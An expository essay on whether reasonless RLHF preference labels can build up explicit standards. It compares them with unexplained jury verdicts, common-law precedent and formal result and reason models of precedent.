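# Do preference labels without reasons keep explicit standards from accumulating?

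## What does a preference label record, and what happens to it in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of their answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes it as the dominant technique for bringing a model's behaviour into line with human goals. A language model first learns to predict the next word from a large body of text, so it can imitate bad writing as well as good. Developers then train it further on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a preference label, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but no reason for it.

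A preference label without reasons is similar to a general verdict, in which a jury finds for one side without explaining why. Courts still need standards for the next case, and developers are in much the same position if they want a model to follow standards that people can state, examine and revise. Whether such standards can build up from preference labels depends on what a label contains and what training does with it.

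The case for asking only for a choice is practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips, which took the evaluator less than an hour. At one bit per choice, that is roughly 112 bytes, or a line or two of text. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own scoring formula, based on backward rotation, height and a few other quantities, and got a less elegant flip. People can often recognise a good performance that they cannot specify. Lambert makes the same point about text in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

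### One comparison

Suppose a user reports a headache and asks what to do. Answer A is "take an aspirin" and answer B is "see a doctor". The annotator chooses A. A developer could record this judgement as a bare label or attach a written reason, called a rationale. Other methods collect critiques, which are written criticisms of a single answer, for use in revising it or in training. Others compute a rule-based reward, a score from checking an answer against written rules.

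| Form of feedback | What the record holds for the headache case |
|---|---|
| Bare label | A is better than B. |
| Label with a rationale | A is better than B, because most headaches pass and the user wants relief now. |
| Critique | Answer A gives no dose and names no symptoms that would call for a doctor. |
| Rule check | Rule: "the answer offers a step the user can take at once". A: yes. B: no. |

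The label alone is consistent with many reasons. The annotator may have thought that most headaches pass, or may have found B dismissive. These reasons can support different answers when the case changes. If the user has had a headache every day for a month, the first reason no longer supports the aspirin answer, but the second still does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is critical and dislike the same caution in casual conversation.

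A label can also record less than the annotator supplied. An early Anthropic interface, which Lambert describes, let annotators add notes and grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the grade to a two-way choice for training the reward model. "Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the one alternative on the screen, so a chosen answer isn't necessarily good. Both answers to the headache question, for example, leave out a great deal.

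Some labels are based on a written principle that they do not record. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model compares two answers under a principle from a short written list, and its choices replace human labels about harm. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a much longer document of this kind to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can then be used to train later versions.

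### From labels to a score

No annotator can judge every answer a model might give. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which learns from the judgements to give any answer a numerical score. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert derives it from the assumption that each answer has a hidden strength p, so that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

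P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the two reward scores affects the prediction. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that an annotator chooses the aspirin, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0, so a single score does not show that an answer is good enough.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely. The loss for each label is −log P(chosen beats rejected). When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 for a label that favors A and 1.31 for a label that favors B. Each label changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, these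 changes cancel out when the gap is about 1. The result is the same whether or not those 73 annotators chose A for the same reason.

One label holds little information. A two-way choice carries at most 1 bit on average, and only when both options are equally likely. At the same 73 to 27 split, it carries −0.73 log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 log₂ 0.27, or about 0.84 bits. At 88 to 12, it carries about 0.53 bits.

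*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a dataset of comparisons encodes, for each prompt and pair of answers, the probability that one answer beats the other. More labels give a better estimate of these same probabilities. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce them exactly only if each answer can be assigned one number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of their numbers. Suppose a third answer, C, is "drink some water and lie down", and most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Training then finds the closest fit it can, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often.

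The target does not include a reason in either case. Two groups of annotators who split 73 to 27 on the headache question for entirely different reasons produce the same target for that pair. The groups may split differently on other pairs, which an investigator could later study, but the training formula does not use the difference between their reasons.

### From the score to the model's behaviour

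In the last step, the language model writes answers that no annotator has seen, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, gives the goal as the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the model's answers move away from those it would have given before this step, which discourages it from producing strange text to raise its score.

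Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It uses the same labels, so it also lacks the reasons for each choice.

### Standards, and three yardsticks for feedback

An explicit normative standard is a statement in words of what makes an answer better or worse, general enough to apply to new cases. "For a mild and familiar symptom, offer a home remedy first and name the signs that call for a doctor" is such a standard. "A is better than B" is too narrow to be one, and a reward model, though it applies to new cases, is not in words. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences miss the meaning of the concepts people use when they evaluate things. They want AI systems to follow normative standards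 that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. People would find it hard to negotiate such standards using only scores.

Accumulation means that past judgements add up to standards that later judges can read, cite, apply and amend. A reward model provides part of this, because developers can apply it to any new answer. But they cannot cite a passage of it, and they can amend it only by changing the data or the training.

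*Auditability* is how far an outsider can find out which standard an annotator applied and check that the annotator did apply it. From the bare headache label, an outsider learns only that A won, and often outsiders cannot see even the label. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that because industrial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

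*Consistency* is how far annotators and judge models (language models that compare or grade answers) treat like cases alike, both compared with each other and over repeated trials. An annotator can be highly consistent and still misunderstand the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Someone who always reads it as "informative" will be consistent on every retest, even if the developers meant something else.

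*Drift* is a gradual, unannounced change in the standard that annotators apply, or in how well the training signal tracks it. An annotator who favours the aspirin in spring and the doctor in autumn may have changed standards, or may have seen cases with more worrying headaches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists changes in labels over time as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The written standard can also change after the labels are collected. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warns that a change in safety policy may leave existing feedback out of date.

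### No standard, or an unreadable one?

The complaint that labels without reasons keep standards from accumulating can mean either that the labels build up no standard at all or that they build one up in the data and the trained model, where nobody can read it.

Two early experiments on summarising text fit the second claim. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had asked annotators only to ensure accuracy. The annotators preferred summaries with whole sentences copied from the source, and the models learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models wrote the longest summaries allowed. The labels had clearly added up to something general enough to shape new summaries, though nobody had written it down. But the researchers could describe it once they looked at the output,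 so "unreadable" is a matter of degree. A preference for a certain kind of confidence would be much harder to spot than copying or length.

Bai and colleagues also make a version of the second claim. They write that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact" of the tens of thousands of labels in a typical project, and add that some set of principles governs any general AI system, even if it stays hidden. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, a model trained on such labels has to reverse-engineer the ideal behaviour from examples.

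The first claim is best supported where values are in dispute. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings used a 100-point scale, so the figure does not carry over directly to two-way choices, and they also accept that annotators probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Both claims can therefore be true of different parts of one dataset. The remedy for a hidden standard is to uncover it, but where annotators had no view, someone would first have to decide what the standard should be.

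### What the annotator is there to do

How much a missing reason matters depends on the annotator's role. Some annotators report their own taste. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this descriptive annotation and treats the resulting dataset as a survey of individual beliefs. Coyne cites Anthropic's early RLHF work, whose researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and reads such judgements as evidence for the designers to weigh. A person who prefers the aspirin answer doesn't have to justify that preference, but a reason would have shown the developer which other answers that person would like.

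Other annotators apply a rule they have been given. Coyne calls this extension, because the annotator extends the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide. The example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A written standard exists from the start, but the link between the rule and the case is not recorded. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators do not keep track of which guidelines they relied on for each item. A label for the aspirin might come from correctly applying a rule about practical help or from misreading a rule about medical advice. The labels also leave out the chat room rulings, which are probably the nearest thing in the project to reasoned decisions.

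Annotators may also speak for a public. On this model, which Coyne calls authority, their judgements count because of who they are, and a representative panel acts as a kind of "mini-legislature". Voters don't have to explain their votes, so the panel still has the right to decide the headache case without giving a reason. But a legislature passes written laws, while a panel that only votes on pairs of answers leaves the developer to decide which other cases each vote applies to.

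Instructions often don't specify the annotator's role. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the community's standards. If three annotators each chose the aspirin for a different one of these reasons, the dataset would contain three identical labels.

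## How do legal standards grow when juries give no reasons?

Twelve jurors can also agree on a result for different reasons. Suppose a train hits a truck at a crossing and the driver sues the railway. Some jurors think the train blew its whistle and the driver ignored it. Others think that there was no whistle, but that the driver should have looked again before crossing. If all twelve find for the railway, the court records only that the railway won.

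A general verdict gives only the result, but American judges can ask a jury for more. In federal civil trials, *Rule 49* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010) also lets them ask for a special verdict, which consists only of written findings on each question of fact, or a general verdict with written questions, which contains both findings and the result.

| Form of verdict | What the jury might return in the crossing case | Who decides the outcome |
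|---|---|---|
| General verdict | For the railway. | The jury |
| General verdict with written questions | The whistle sounded. The driver could have seen the train in time. For the railway. | The jury, though the judge checks the result against the answers |
| Special verdict | The whistle sounded. The driver could have seen the train in time. | The judge, who applies the law to the findings |

If the jury's answers agree with each other but not with its general verdict, the judge can follow the answers, send the jury back to think again or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

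Even when a jury answers written questions, it doesn't give its reasons. If a form asks whether the driver took reasonable care and the jury answers "no", the answer shows where the driver's case failed, but not what the jury thought reasonable care required.

A general verdict also sets no precedent, meaning an earlier decision that later courts may treat as an example or a rule. The next jury in a crossing case normally learns nothing about the last one, and the verdict contains no statement of law for it to follow. In *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio R.R. Co.* (1948), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the legal scholar Edson Sunderland's complaint that nobody can tell from a general verdict what facts the jury found, what law it used or how it applied the law to the facts. A judge's written judgment sets out the facts and explains why they lead to the result, so later judges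 can ask whether a new case has the same facts and whether the same explanation applies.

### What a reason adds

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A judge who writes that a driver loses "because he did not look" has said something about every driver who does not look. Schauer thinks this commits the judge, though not absolutely, to deciding the next such case the same way. The annotator who preferred the aspirin because most headaches pass has likewise taken a position on sore throats and stiff necks, whereas a label without a reason covers only the pair being compared.

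Reasons also show an appeal court what to correct. A trial judge may explain several legal theories to a jury, any of which could support a verdict for the same side. *Toward a Uniform Rule*, a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes the traditional rule for civil cases, which required the appeal court to order a new trial if one of these theories was unsound and the jury could have relied on it. One unsound theory out of thirty-one could therefore undo a verdict that the other thirty supported. Some courts now ask first whether the error was harmless, but they have to answer without knowing which theory the jury used.

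A developer who withdraws one of the annotators' instructions has a similar problem, because labels without reasons don't show which choices relied on it. The developer can pay to collect the labels again or keep using some that were based on the withdrawn instruction.

Courts usually can't learn a jury's reasons by asking the jurors. *Twelve Angrier Men* (Curci, 2019) describes an American rule of evidence that stops jurors from testifying about their deliberations, with a few exceptions. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule and refused to consider jurors' reports that members of the jury had used alcohol, marijuana and cocaine during the trial. In 2017 the Court made an exception for cases in which a juror clearly states that they relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

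### From many verdicts to one rule

Bare verdicts can still contribute to a standard if somebody else writes it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later became a Supreme Court justice, explained how in *The Common Law* (1881). A negligence claim raises the questions of what the defendant did and whether that conduct was good enough. Holmes thought that judges leave the second question to a jury when they have no clear view and want the opinion of people with practical experience. He called this "a temporary surrender of a judicial function". If the same situation keeps coming up, the judge should learn from the verdicts. If juries usually blame the conduct or usually excuse it, the judge can turn that pattern into a rule. If they go back and forth, the judge has to choose.

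Holmes's examples show how decisions can narrow down where a legal line falls. Massachusetts courts had held that a child aged two years and four months, sent alone across a city street for no good reason, could not recover damages for a negligent injury. They also held that letting a boy of eight go out alone was not necessarily negligent, and they left it to the jury to decide the case of a boy of ten who was out after dark. English judges had gone further in disputes over blocked windows, and were inclined to say that a new building should ordinarily be no taller than its distance from the window.

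Holmes accepted that this method needs cases that recur in much the same form and depend on a few facts. Many accidents aren't like that, and judges then leave the whole question to the jury. Holmes also made an exception for standards that change rapidly, such as those for some questions of medical treatment. A rule drawn from old choices about headaches could also be out of date.

The method also requires a judge who knows the facts behind the verdicts, because a tally of wins and losses would not show which cases to count together. Holmes's judge has sat through the trials, knows what each defendant did, and can see that worn stairs are one kind of case and falling barrels another. The judge uses these categories to put the pattern of the juries' verdicts into words. Formal models of precedent examine how much facts and outcomes can determine without a judge's categories and wording.

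Holmes wrote a rule of this kind in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train travelling at 60 miles an hour or more had killed Nathan Goodman when he drove a truck, in daylight, onto a crossing he knew. He had slowed to 5 or 6 miles an hour, and his widow argued that a building had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury found for her and an appeal court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court reversed it. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle". According to the official summary of his opinion, when the standard of conduct is clear, courts should lay it down themselves rather than leave the question of due care to a jury.

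Holmes departed sharply here from the method of *The Common Law*. He based the rule on his own reasoning that a driver at a railway track knows the train will not stop for him, so he has to stop for the train. He did not cite a series of juries that had blamed drivers for staying in their seats, and the jury in this case had sided with the driver.

The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck before a crossing with four tracks. Box cars on the first track hid the main line behind it. He looked, listened, heard no bell or whistle and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The trial judge directed a verdict for the railway, and the appeal court upheld it, relying on *Goodman*. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a jury should decide whether Pokora had been reasonably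 careful.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered in his opinion what would have happened if Pokora had followed Holmes's rule. A train that was out of sight when Pokora looked could have reached the crossing by the time he drove onto it, since a train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. If Pokora had left the truck on the first track, the box cars might have rolled into it. If he had left it at the kerb, his observations would have been worthless by the time he walked back. Cardozo also noted that drivers rarely get out to look. He agreed that Goodman should have lost, because Goodman had 18 feet in which the train was plainly visible, but he considered the remark about getting out unnecessary to that decision. He wrote that courts should take standards of prudent conduct from the facts of life, and should be especially cautious when the standards have "no background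 of experience" behind them.

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer distinguishes statutes whose words do not settle a case from statutes whose words settle it badly. Holmes's rule was not a statute, but it settled Pokora's case badly. Lower courts had applied the rule and argued about it, and because it was in writing, Cardozo could identify the sentence that went too far and limit it. He could not have done this if the harshness toward drivers had come from a series of jury verdicts without reasons.

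A reasoned decision can also leave the standard open. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 California case about claims for emotional injury. The court rejected the existing test and said such claims would depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, but it gave no determinate guidance on what that meant. Similarly, an annotator who writes "A is more helpful" doesn't tell later annotators how to judge helpfulness.

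### The case for silence

In a well-known story, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, advises the new governor of a West Indian island to decide promptly and never explain, because "your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." WIST's *Murray, William*, a page on a quotation site, traces these words to an 1867 book, published more than seventy years after Mansfield died, so he may never have said them. *Goodman* fits the advice fairly well, since Cardozo kept Holmes's decision but cut back his reason. The advice suits someone with good judgement who has to settle the case at hand, but it does little for the next governor, who inherits a list of outcomes and may not have the same judgement.

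Leaving reasons unstated can also help people agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which judges agree on how to decide a case but not on a general theory behind the decision. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), presents them as a way for law to develop gradually in a society whose members hold different values. These judges usually give a reason, though, and leave out only the deeper theory. One judge may care most about liberty and another about welfare, yet both can sign an opinion holding that drivers must look before they cross. Similarly, annotators with different values could agree that an answer about a headache should name the symptoms that call for a doctor. Sunstein's argument therefore supports short, modest rationales better than it supports bare labels.

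In criminal trials, not having to give reasons protects the jury's power to acquit someone whom the law would convict, which lawyers call jury nullification. Sood explains in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021) that nullification accounts for much of American judges' hostility to special verdicts in criminal cases. In 1969 a federal appeals court overturned convictions in the case of Benjamin Spock, the paediatrician and anti-war campaigner, partly because the trial judge had put a series of special questions to the jury. The court thought there was no easier way to reach a guilty verdict than to approach it "step by step", and wanted jurors to be able to consider more than logic.

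Because juries give no reasons, a conviction can also stand when jurors misunderstood the law or were biased against the defendant, as Sood points out. Curci describes a case in which the court refused a defendant's request for written questions on the ground that juries must be free from judicial control. There is little evidence on which danger is greater. Sood found only two published empirical studies of verdict formats: an experiment on civil cases and a field study that did not test the formats experimentally.

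### Juries that explain themselves

Some European courts have sought a compromise between requiring juries to explain their verdicts and leaving verdicts unexplained. *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018) describes *Taxquet v. Belgium*, a case at the European Court of Human Rights. Belgian jurors answered a list of questions from the judge and were legally required to follow their sincere belief, but not to explain it. In 2009 the European court found that Taxquet had not had a fair trial, because the jury had not given enough reasons and the judge's questions had been vague. Its Grand Chamber upheld this finding in 2010, but added that a jury need not give reasons if other protections are available. The concern was that defendants might think a verdict arbitrary if they could not see the basis for it.

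Spain requires its juries to explain their verdicts. Nine jurors vote on a list of questions from the judge. They need seven votes to find a fact against the accused but only five to find one in the accused's favour. They then write a short explanation of why they considered each fact proved or not proved, and can ask a legally trained court clerk to help with the wording. One jury gave "witnesses" as its reason for an acquittal. The judge reviews each jury's explanation, and an appeal court can reverse a verdict that lacks adequate reasons. Judges disagree about what is adequate. Some want a detailed account of the jury's whole process, while others accept a general reference to the evidence.

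These explanations help an appeal court check a verdict, but they are unlikely to build up a legal standard, because they cover why the jurors believed that something happened and not why the law should treat it as a crime. A rationale attached to a preference label can have the same gap. An auditor who reads "Answer A offers something to take now and answer B does not" learns what the annotator noticed. The rationale supports a standard only if the annotator also thinks that answers about mild symptoms should offer something the user can do at once.

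Burd and Hans doubted that having to explain a verdict makes it more accurate, partly because some psychological studies suggest that people decide first and reason afterwards. When they wrote, no experiment had compared reasoned, special and general verdicts directly. They recommended keeping the general verdict until there was good evidence that reasoned verdicts were better.

### How far annotators resemble jurors

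Jurors hear one case, receive instructions on the law and argue until enough of them agree, so they give each other reasons even if the court never hears them. Annotators also receive instructions, but they mostly work alone and may judge thousands of pairs without ever putting a reason into words.

Annotation has some advantages over a trial as a source of standards. A developer can show the same pair of answers to a hundred annotators, but no court tries the same accident before a hundred juries. A later reader can also study exactly what the annotator saw. The developer can ask annotators for their reasons, and an annotator who has judged thousands of pairs may have learned enough to suggest a rule, like Holmes's experienced judge.

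The arguments for protecting a jury's silence are weaker for annotators. An annotator choosing between two answers about a headache isn't protecting a defendant from an unjust law. If a company wants annotators to apply its policy, it has little reason to protect their power to ignore it. Nullification makes more sense when annotators represent a public, since some may choose an answer that the instructions rule out because they think the instructions are wrong. But without a reason, this protest looks the same as a careless mistake, so the developer would not know that anyone had objected.

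Caputo argues that training data guide an AI model much as precedents guide a court. The model extends patterns from past examples to a new prompt, and Caputo likens its answer to a holding, the rule a court applies in deciding a case. When past examples support several answers equally well, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers try to train models to follow values such as helpfulness. Caputo relates the written principles of Constitutional AI to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should use general moral principles when existing law does not settle a case.

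The comparison is less convincing for bare labels. Caputo describes judging as ending with reasons that inform later decisions, and a preference label omits those reasons. Labels also lack the authority of precedents. Judges sometimes have to follow an earlier decision they think is wrong, and a higher court can overrule it by name. A label only slightly changes a reward model's scores, and no later annotator has to follow it or explain why a new case is different.

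Caputo proposes using AI to write rules together with examples that illustrate them, and then asking people to respond to both. This would help identify which features make two cases alike. Holmes expected trial judges to identify those features by watching many juries. In a project that only fits a reward model to labels, nobody is responsible for identifying them.

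## What do past outcomes settle about the next case?

Formal models of precedent skip the step that Holmes left to trial judges. They assume everyone already agrees on the relevant features of each case, and work out what past decisions require in a new one. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) proposed two such models. In the result model, a precedent consists of the facts and the outcome. In the reason model, the court also names the facts that were enough to decide the case. Comparing the two models shows how much a stated reason adds.

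### Two models of precedent

Both models describe a case as a set of factors, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates them with disputes about animals on aeroplanes. Suppose an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog, and the passenger sues for discrimination. The dog is an assistance animal (p1) and is on a leash (p2), which both favour the passenger. It also poses a safety or hygiene risk (d1), which favours the airline. The court finds for the passenger.

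A second passenger then brings an assistance dog that poses the same risk but has no leash, so the new case contains p1 and d1 but not p2. In the result model, a precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no new factor for the loser. The second passenger's case fails this test because p2 is missing, so the court can decide either way.

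Suppose the first court had explained that the passenger won because the dog was an assistance animal. In the reason model, that explanation ranks p1 above d1, whether or not the dog is on a leash. The airline has only d1 on its side in the new case, so the second passenger must win.

| New case | Precedent with outcome only | Precedent with the reason "assistance animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog, leash, no risk | Passenger wins | Passenger wins |
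| Assistance dog, no leash, risk | Open | Passenger wins |
| Assistance dog, leash, risk, no advance notice to the airline | Open | Open |
| Ordinary dog, leash, risk | Open | Open |

The reason does not settle the case in which no advance notice was given, because the first court never weighed that factor. A later court can distinguish the precedent, which means pointing to a relevant difference and deciding the other way.

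Giving a reason has the same effect as deciding an extra case. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) translate a precedent with a reason into one without by deleting the winner's factors that the court did not name. The ruling on the first dog, together with its reason, therefore constrains later courts exactly as much as a ruling without a reason in favour of an assistance dog with no leash. Outcomes alone can constrain later courts as much as a reason does if the right case is decided, but a court usually has to wait for someone to bring that case.

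### How much further a reason reaches

The difference is easy to count. Suppose the law recognises n factors for the winning side, and the precedent contains p of them, along with d factors for the loser. In the result model, a new case must contain all p of the winner's factors. The other n − p may each be present or absent, and so may each of the loser's d factors, which gives 2^(n−p) × 2^d situations that the precedent settles. If the court names only k of the winner's factors as sufficient, the new case has to contain only those k, and the number rises to 2^(n−k) × 2^d. Dividing the second number by the first gives

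2^(n−k) / 2^(n−p) = 2^(p−k).

A court that names one factor out of five as its reason therefore settles 2^4, or 16, times as many situations as a court that gives no reason. Each factor left out of the reason doubles the number of situations settled, because a later case no longer needs to contain that factor, so a court that names all five settles no more than one that gives no reason.

Even with a short reason, a precedent settles only a small part of a complicated area of law. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses CATO, a computer model of American trade secrets law with 13 factors favoring each side, which allow about 67 million different case descriptions. A precedent with five factors for the plaintiff and three for the defendant settles 2,048 of them if the court gives no reason. If the court names one factor as its reason, the precedent settles 32,768,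 still only about 0.05% of the total. Many of the combinations may never occur in practice, but Bench-Capon's conclusion does not depend on the exact share. He concludes that lawyers can too easily escape a precedent by finding a factor that differs, and that the reason model only partly solves this problem.

Bench-Capon solves this by dividing each case into issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether its owner kept it secret. Each issue depends on at most five things, so at most 32 decisions would settle it. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue, even if the courts gave only outcomes. But outcomes alone are enough only because somebody had already written down the questions. The main divisions come from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law.

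*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, shows what a court's explanation can add within a single issue. Mason had taken measures to protect the recipe, and the drink was unique, but the distillery argued that others could easily copy it. Mason won. From the outcome alone, a later defendant could argue that Mason would have lost if the drink had not been unique. The court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed copying, so Bench-Capon takes the decision to mean that security measures alone can outweigh ease of copying.

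A reason has this effect only if later courts respect it. A court that dislikes the result for the dog without a leash might say that the first decision also depended on the leash, which would change the reason from p1 to p1 and p2. Mullins proves that if courts can do this freely, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, because they can add every factor the first court left out. Mullins would treat such rereadings as a limited form of overruling, which needs more justification than distinguishing does.

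A similar collapse occurred when researchers extended the reason model to features that vary by degree, such as how secret a recipe was. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) calls this result surprising and proposes a change that keeps the two models distinct. Degrees matter for language models too, because one answer is often only somewhat clearer or safer than another.

### From precedents to preference labels

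Caputo's comparison of training data with precedents also has a formal version, which treats each example's features as the facts and its label as the verdict. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, point out that training examples readily fit the result model but do not fit the reason model. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, sees the reason model as a promising basis for teaching norms to AI systems, a compromise between writing the norms by hand and learning them from data.

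For a preference label, the factors are the ways the two answers differ. Suppose the aspirin answer offers relief at once and has a kinder tone, while the doctor answer is more cautious. The annotator chooses the aspirin answer. In the next pair, about a sore throat, one answer offers relief at once and the other is more cautious, but both are equally kind. The first label alone doesn't determine which to choose, because the kinder tone may have mattered to the annotator. If the annotator had given "it offers relief at once" as the reason, the reason model would require choosing the answer that offers relief at once.

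A preference label without a reason still settles some new pairs. Suppose a rater preferred an answer about a sore throat that offered immediate relief over one that was more cautious. If a new pair differs in the same way, but the answer offering relief is also kinder, that answer should win again. Outcomes alone therefore constrain later choices only where the new choice is at least as easy as the old one.

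Developers, unlike courts, don't have to wait for the right case. They can write two answers that differ only in relief and caution and ask an annotator to choose. By Liu and colleagues' translation, a bare label on that pair is as useful as the rationale would have been on the original pair. But developers have to suspect that tone might matter before they remove it from the comparison, and the original label doesn't show that it might.

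The translation also assumes that people agree on the factors and on which answer each one favours. Each factor must favour the same side whatever other factors are present. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example in which this fails. Rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. Similarly, users may like short answers and plain-spoken answers but find an answer dismissive when it is both short and plain-spoken.

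Finally, the models do not allow for mistakes. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the result model on 5,873 records of people charged with crimes in the United States, using factors such as age and number of earlier offences. Each record showed whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the rest. One 23-year-old man had 11 earlier offences and did not reoffend. If his record is treated as a precedent, the model requires an outcome of no reoffending in 4,036 records, but 1,765 of those people had reoffended.

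These labels recorded people's behaviour, which no one expects to follow precedent. The researchers therefore kept only age and number of earlier offences, and replaced the labels with the predictions of a short written rule. This made the data fully consistent, and six cases settled everything the whole dataset did. Only some combinations of age 69 or over with four or more earlier offences remained open. A few outcomes can therefore settle most of what a rule decides when there are only two features and every label follows the rule exactly.

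Preference labels probably fall somewhere between these two datasets. Annotators make judgements, often under instructions, but they also make mistakes and contradict each other by choosing different answers from the same pair. Courts contradict each other too, but in common law systems the more recent decision of the higher court prevails, as Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) describe in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*. Annotators usually have no such ranking.

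### How a reward model goes further

A reward model can tolerate contradictions because it predicts how often annotators will choose each answer. It can also decide cases that the precedents leave open by assuming that the reward has a particular form. The simplest assumption is that each advantage adds a fixed number of points to an answer's reward.

Suppose annotators choose a more accurate answer over a friendlier one 73% of the time, and a clearer answer over a shorter one just as often. Each result corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1. Let answer A be more accurate and clearer, and answer B friendlier and shorter. If the two gaps can be added, the total gap is 2 and the model predicts that 88% of annotators will choose A.

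Neither of Horty's models would settle this case, even if both earlier results were unanimous. A judge could still choose B by citing friendliness and brevity together, because no earlier decision weighed that combination. The 88% prediction comes partly from the labels and partly from the assumption that points can be added. For a user in distress, a short and friendly answer might be worth far more than the sum of the two advantages, and the earlier comparisons could not have shown this.

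Most reward models for language are neural networks, which learn their own features instead of adding up points from a list, so their assumptions are much harder to state. Anyone who later tries to extract written principles from the labels also has to choose how to extend them to new cases.

### When majorities disagree with themselves

Collecting reasons does not guarantee that a group's judgements will be consistent. Suppose response A answers a medical question and response B declines to answer it. Three annotators each prefer A only if it is both accurate and safe.

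| | Is A accurate? | Is A safe? | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | B |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | B |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | B |

The group's judgments are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent. A majority considers A accurate and a majority considers it safe, yet a majority prefers B. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Iuliano's *Jury Voting Paradoxes* traces it to the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, who described it in 1921.

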